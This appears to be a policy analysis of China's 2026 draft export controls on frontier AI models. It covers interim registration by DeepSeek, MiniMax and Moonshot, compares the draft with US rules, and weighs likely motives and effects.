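DeepSeek and MiniMax are the first companies known to have registered. How their status is described depends partly on the translation. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an English version in which they "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". In the Chinese text, Yuyuan Tantian wrote only that they had completed the registration formalities and then carried out open releases and overseas licensing. The Chinese wording fits Announcement No. 48, which has companies register without officials granting them anything. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

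MiniMax's registration covers some recently released models and some it had not yet released, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). This suggests that a developer can register a model before launch, without waiting for the files to be ready. It also means that MOFCOM learns about at least some models before the public does.

It is less clear what DeepSeek registered. It may have registered DeepInfer, its internal software for running models. DeepSeek published the software on 20 October, according to headlines on the page of 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). The draft restricts methods of running a model that ranks in the global top ten, so DeepSeek may have thought the software was on the list. If so, it registered and published the software within four days of the announcement.

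An analyst at a brokerage told 财联社 that some foreign customers had been hesitant about the legal status of Chinese models, and that a working registration procedure should reassure them. The founder of an AI start-up that sells to businesses abroad said smaller companies had been cautious because they had to judge the limits for themselves. They still have to do so, but now have two examples to follow.

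Two lawyers from the firm Dacheng, who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that the final control points for AI reflected many of the concerns companies had raised about a version from a few months earlier. They said companies still wanted to know whether the ministries would publish clearer operating instructions. A large developer can call the ministry or hire lawyers, but a start-up with ten employees may have only the announcement and its annexes to work from.

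Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro after registration began. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active at a time, according to 金融界's *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro，完整模型权重计划11月4日前开放* (2026). The total is well above the draft's limit of 2 trillion. Moonshot made the model by further training the public model Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning, so the new weights were not public at the launch on 24 October. On the ordinary reading of the announcement, Moonshot had to register before publishing them.

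Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November and published them that day. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that they were available on Hugging Face for anyone to install. There appears to be no public report that Moonshot registered the model, or that officials delayed its release or objected to it. Moonshot may have registered without announcing it, as nothing requires a company to make its registration public.

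The release suggests that registration need not disrupt a developer's schedule, even for one of the largest Chinese models. It is weaker evidence that officials never intervene, because a developer that shelves a model after a call from the ministry has little reason to announce it, and state media have more reason to report the registrations that went well.

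## Whether these are China's first export controls on frontier AI

The 2026 draft is probably China's first attempt to restrict exports of the most capable general-purpose AI models by a stated threshold. China has restricted exports of other AI technologies since 2020. Because the new entries are still a draft, China does not yet require a licence to export the general-purpose models they cover.

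Several accounts presented the draft as something new. Chan's report was headlined "After years of U.S. export bans, China plans its own". DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) used "foundation models" to mean large general-purpose models. 荣 wrote that Chinese AI governance had entered a stage that puts technological sovereignty first. A reader could conclude that these are China's first export controls on frontier AI, but that claim might mean any of three things.

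| Claim | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| China has never controlled exports of AI before | No. It restricted five AI technologies in 2020 |
| China has never before singled out the most capable general-purpose models by a stated threshold | Probably |
| China now requires a licence to export such models | No. Only interim registration is in force |

### Earlier Chinese controls on AI

The restrictions of August 2020 covered recommendation algorithms and speech technology, among other things, regardless of how well the technology performed. CSET's translation of the July 2025 catalogue includes the current versions of these restrictions. The 2023 entry on machine translation sets a minimum score, so China had already used a performance threshold for one kind of AI, though not for general-purpose models.

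An earlier control could also be on the dual-use lists, which CSET counts separately from the catalogue. The best-known items on those lists are materials and drones, and there is probably no entry for general-purpose AI models. The nearest precedent is a control on rare earths that MOFCOM announced in October 2025. It called for case-by-case review of certain exports if the buyer wanted the metals for developing AI with potential military uses. MOFCOM suspended the control a month later during a truce with the United States.

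Article 12 of the Export Control Law also covers items that are not on any list. An exporter needs a licence if it knows, or if officials notify it, that an item could endanger national security or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Before October 2026, officials could have used this article to stop the export of a particular AI model, but there is no known case in which they did.

The word "frontier" fits some of the 23 proposed AI technologies much better than others. It suits the entry for models that are very large or rank in the global top ten, but not voiceprint recognition or a small model that a carmaker trained on important data.

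Interim registration is the only part of the new rules in force, and it applies to frontier models because they are on the draft list. It is a duty to inform officials, so "China's first reporting rule for exports of frontier AI" would be accurate now. If the ministries adopt the entry for the largest and best models, "first export controls on frontier AI" will probably be accurate too.

### How the draft compares with American rules

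The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold comes from American rules. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers who trained a model with more computing than that to tell the government, describe how they protected the weights, and report the results of safety tests. The order did not require them to get permission to export a model, so it was closer to interim registration than to a licence. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

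Five days before the revocation, the Commerce Department had published its AI Diffusion rule, which used the same figure for an actual export control. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries could send the weights to most places without a licence, but the department would almost certainly have refused an application to send them to China. It withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

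The American government acted more directly in June 2026. Chan reports that the Commerce Department asked the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The government later lifted the restrictions.

| | Executive order, 2023 | Diffusion rule, 2025 | Request to Anthropic, 2026 | China's 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
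| What it asked of developers | Report to the government | Get a licence to export weights | Bar foreign nationals | Get a licence to transfer core technologies |
| Which models | Over 10²⁶ operations | Closed models, at least 10²⁶ operations | Two named models | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 2 trillion parameters, or in the global top ten |
| Did the country matter? | No | Yes, in three groups | All foreigners | Same thresholds everywhere, but extra help for members of one organisation |
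| Could foreigners use the model as an online service? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Status | Revoked | Withdrawn | Lifted | Not adopted |

The table leaves out the Chinese tests based on training data, which have no counterpart in the two American rules.

The parameter and ranking tests make a large practical difference because, by ChinaTalk's estimate, an entry with only the American figure would cover no Chinese model released so far. The figure is a more realistic limit for American models, whose developers have more computing power.

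The ranking test in the Chinese draft also lacks an exemption that the Diffusion rule had. That rule did not cover open models, or closed models weaker than the best open one, because a foreign buyer could download something better. If the fourth-best model in the world were open, the Chinese draft would still restrict a closed Chinese model ranked seventh, while the Diffusion rule would not have covered a closed American model of the same rank.

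This suggests that the two governments were trying to protect different things. The American exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep rivals from reaching a certain level of AI capability, since controls are useless once that capability is public. The Chinese test makes more sense if the aim is to keep a leading company's know-how from a competitor, because a buyer that could already download a better model might still want the Chinese model's code and training methods.

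### From the July reports to the October draft

Officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuan Tantian. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that officials were consulting with companies. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, written that month, states that MOFCOM was leading the closed-door talks and that China's state planning agency was also involved. The published evidence consisted of reports of meetings and one unofficial proposal from legal scholars.

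The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The ministries' October text is far from the strict end of that range.

| Subject | Options reported in the summer | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign use of the most advanced models | Possible limits on access | No limit on use through an API, app or website |
| The most capable future models | Might have to stay in China | Licence for a private transfer; automatic licence for an open release |
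| Training data | Possible export controls | Controls on models trained on core or important data |
| Basic AI tools | Light registration | Outside the new entries |

According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, companies warned regulators during the consultation that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete globally, because fewer foreigners would adopt their technology. Developers abroad can download and adapt several of the Chinese models, which they cannot do with many leading American ones. A Chinese company that could no longer publish its weights would lose that advantage. It would have to compete through online services, and foreign customers might hesitate to send their data to China.

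The draft answers this objection fairly well, since it leaves services alone and makes open releases easy to approve.

How much the ministries conceded is less clear. The proposal to keep the best models in China may have come from the scholars or from one agency, and MOFCOM may never have supported it. State media also have a reason to describe the consultation as a success. The early draft that companies saw would be the clearest evidence, but the ministries have not published it.

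### Routine management aimed at no country

MOFCOM says the revision is part of its routine management of technology trade and is not directed at any country. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) and Global Times reported this explanation. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) added that China wanted to protect core technologies while staying open to trade.

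Much supports the view that the proposal is a routine update to the catalogue. The ministries have revised the catalogue four times since 2001, and they issued this proposal as a public draft, as usual. Almost half the proposed technologies are unrelated to AI. China also has much more technology to protect than when it wrote the first catalogue, so one would expect it to add to the list. Global Times reports that China holds about 60 per cent of the world's AI patents, and that foreign licensing deals for its new drugs exceeded $130 billion in 2025.

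But interim registration was not routine, since the ministries had apparently never imposed duties on exporters while a draft was open for comment. They could have waited a few months for the final text. Their decision not to wait suggests they were worried about transfers already being prepared, or wanted to know about them before settling the thresholds. The fact that the ministries routinely revise the list also does not explain why they chose agents and very large models in 2026.

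### Keeping dangerous abilities under control

MOFCOM's spokesperson listed safety first among the reasons for the AI entries. Attacks that use AI-generated malicious code can spread across borders, so China has reason to block exports of tools that generate it, even to friendly buyers.

The timing supports this account. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how much a frontier model could speed up cyberattacks, which worried the Chinese government, according to AsiaOne. In September 2026, a month before the draft, China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. An export ban on tools for automated attacks fits what the two governments were discussing.

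Most of the draft fits this explanation less well. If the ministries were mainly worried about what foreigners could do with Chinese models, they would have tested the models for dangerous abilities. Instead, they chose size, general rankings and training data as their criteria. They also left online access unrestricted, so a foreign hacker could use a controlled model through an API, subject only to the developer's own safeguards.

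The lenient treatment of open releases is the biggest problem with safety as an explanation for the controls. Yuyuan Tantian's safety argument for open weights reasonably defends open models in general, but it would not justify publishing a model that is unusually good at attacking power stations. Safety is therefore a convincing reason for the entries on cyber tools but a weak one for the rest.

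### Keeping companies and know-how from foreign buyers

The strongest case for this account rests on Meta's purchase of Manus, which 荣 thinks did much to push the new controls forward. The timing fits, because officials were working on the catalogue in the same months that the government examined and prohibited the deal. The draft then proposed an entry for agents, and interim registration covered foreign takeovers.

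Yuyuan Tantian similarly says the new system should help officials identify and block sensitive transfers disguised as ordinary business cooperation. In Global Times, Cui Fan, the professor who linked the catalogue to the sale of TikTok in 2020, said revising the list would prevent China's most advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners.

This explanation accounts for more of the draft's details than the others. MOFCOM would restrict a private transfer of a model to a foreign company, but make it easier for a Chinese company to put the same model on its own cloud abroad. It would allow a chip designer to use a foreign factory, but restrict the transfer of the design to a foreign partner that wants to learn from it. The technology crosses the border in all four cases, but MOFCOM would restrict only the two in which a foreign competitor gains control of it. Open releases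 are the exception, since they also reach competitors but benefit China's industry in return.

The Manus sale does not explain everything in the draft. Manus relied largely on other companies' models, so its sale did not show a need for the tests on compute and parameters. The restrictions on models trained on sensitive data follow from China's data laws and would make sense even if no foreigner wanted to buy a Chinese developer. The ministries have also not named Manus as a reason for the draft in any published document.

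### An answer to American controls

For years the United States has kept China from buying the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan that the draft could be a response to Western countries' rules on sovereignty over AI and other key technologies. Cui complained that certain countries restrict China's research while pressing it to hand over technology.

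The draft could also give Chinese negotiators something to trade, because the ministries can raise a threshold or delay an entry without repealing a law. MOFCOM suspended its rare-earth controls in that way in 2025, and a restriction on TikTok's algorithm became part of a trade settlement. After President Xi's visit to the United States in September, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and to begin talks on AI, according to China Money Network.

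China's relationship with the United States was still tense when the draft appeared. Five days later, on 21 October, MOFCOM said that China firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, as Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported. This tension makes it plausible that officials welcomed a new source of pressure, but it does not show that they wrote the entries for that purpose.

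A threat is useful in negotiations only if the other side needs what it would lose. Rare earths gave China leverage because foreign factories had to stop work when supplies ran out. American companies need unpublished Chinese AI technology less, since their own leading models are generally stronger and they could still use the published Chinese models under the draft. The solar entries probably give China more leverage, because foreign factories depend on Chinese production lines.

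Officials had also been preparing the draft for months before the September visit, so they did not write it simply to answer that visit or the American request to Anthropic in June. The controls do give China leverage in the negotiations, and this may be one reason officials published the draft in October.

### Rules that other countries might adopt

Yuyuan Tantian argues that a catalogue with open, non-discriminatory rules based on technical measurements could become a reference for other countries and give China more influence over international rules. It contrasts such rules with two American ideas: the country groups of the Diffusion rule and a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for democracies to control the supply chain together.

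The argument has some force. Many governments outside both camps dislike being sorted into trusted and untrusted countries, and they could copy a numerical threshold more easily than an alliance. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is an encouraging example. It first appeared in an American order, and Chinese officials used it after the American government had withdrawn both rules that contained it.

The rest of the design would be less useful to other governments. A country with no model in the global top ten gains nothing from controlling the export of such models, and a government that wanted to copy the agent benchmarks would first need to know how MOFCOM intends to measure them.

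China could still spread the approach through the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose members it has promised extra help with technology exports. MOFCOM's spokesperson linked that help to building capacity in developing countries and making rules together. The help could persuade members to support Chinese standards in return for access to Chinese technology, though such an exchange would make the system somewhat less neutral.

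### Why some analysts expect little effect

Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics told the press that an export control is usually not an export ban, China Money Network reported. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in the consultation, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies could apply for licences and would not have to change their overseas plans. Rong expects little change for ordinary users.

These forecasts are based on how most Chinese AI companies now earn money abroad. They either sell access to a model or publish its weights and sell related services, and the draft interferes little with either approach. Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights in November is an early case that supports the forecasts.

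The effect would be greater on companies that install private models for foreign customers or license technology to foreign partners. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that the draft could affect foreign companies' access to key technologies. A foreign carmaker that buys finished cars or uses a Chinese chatbot would be little affected, but one that wants the source code of its Chinese partner's assisted-driving agent might have to wait weeks before the two companies could start negotiating.

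Liu's reassurance also depends on officials granting most licences. There are no published figures on applications under the existing catalogue, so nobody outside the government can estimate how often officials refuse them. A company whose plans depend on one important private transfer has more reason to worry than one with thousands of API customers.

### American retaliation

Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society, a former American trade negotiator, saw the draft as a sign that the trade truce was fragile. According to China Money Network, she warned that the United States might soon retaliate with its own restrictions because China was tightening control over strategic exports.

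Within weeks, the United States announced a new restriction on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, effective 19 November. This fits Cutler's forecast, but the United States has repeatedly tightened its chip controls since 2022, and this restriction closed a well-known gap in them. The Commerce Department might have issued it at the same time even if China had proposed nothing.

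The United States would find it hard to retaliate against the draft itself. It could restrict its own model weights, but its leading developers already keep most of them private. It could ban Americans from using Chinese models, but that would hurt American companies that have built products on them. Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, described to Chan a more gradual result, in which access to technology becomes fragmented in the same way as trade and investment. That seems more likely than a single act of retaliation.

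### Fewer open releases

Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but advised readers to stop assuming that every future model from Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek would be available worldwide, at once and with its weights. It also advised companies whose products depend on one of these models to have another supplier ready. It gave this advice in July, when the government was still discussing whether the best models should stay in China, so the October draft removes part of the reason for it.

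The advice still makes sense for a business that a delay would hurt badly. Users of a published model expect corrections and new versions, and each new version above the thresholds would need its own filing. A supplier could therefore have a legal model today but not know when it could release the next one.

American policy could also limit the spread of open Chinese models. The Trivium China Podcast pointed out in July that while China was considering how freely its models could be exported, the United States was considering how freely to let them in. If the American government discouraged their use, Chinese developers would gain less from publishing them, even with an automatic licence.

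Developers also have commercial reasons to keep a model private. Training costs are rising, and a company can charge more for a model that nobody else can run. A fall in open releases would therefore not by itself show that the export rules caused it. Better evidence would be a gap between a model's release in China and the publication of its weights, especially if the gap grew only for models above the thresholds.
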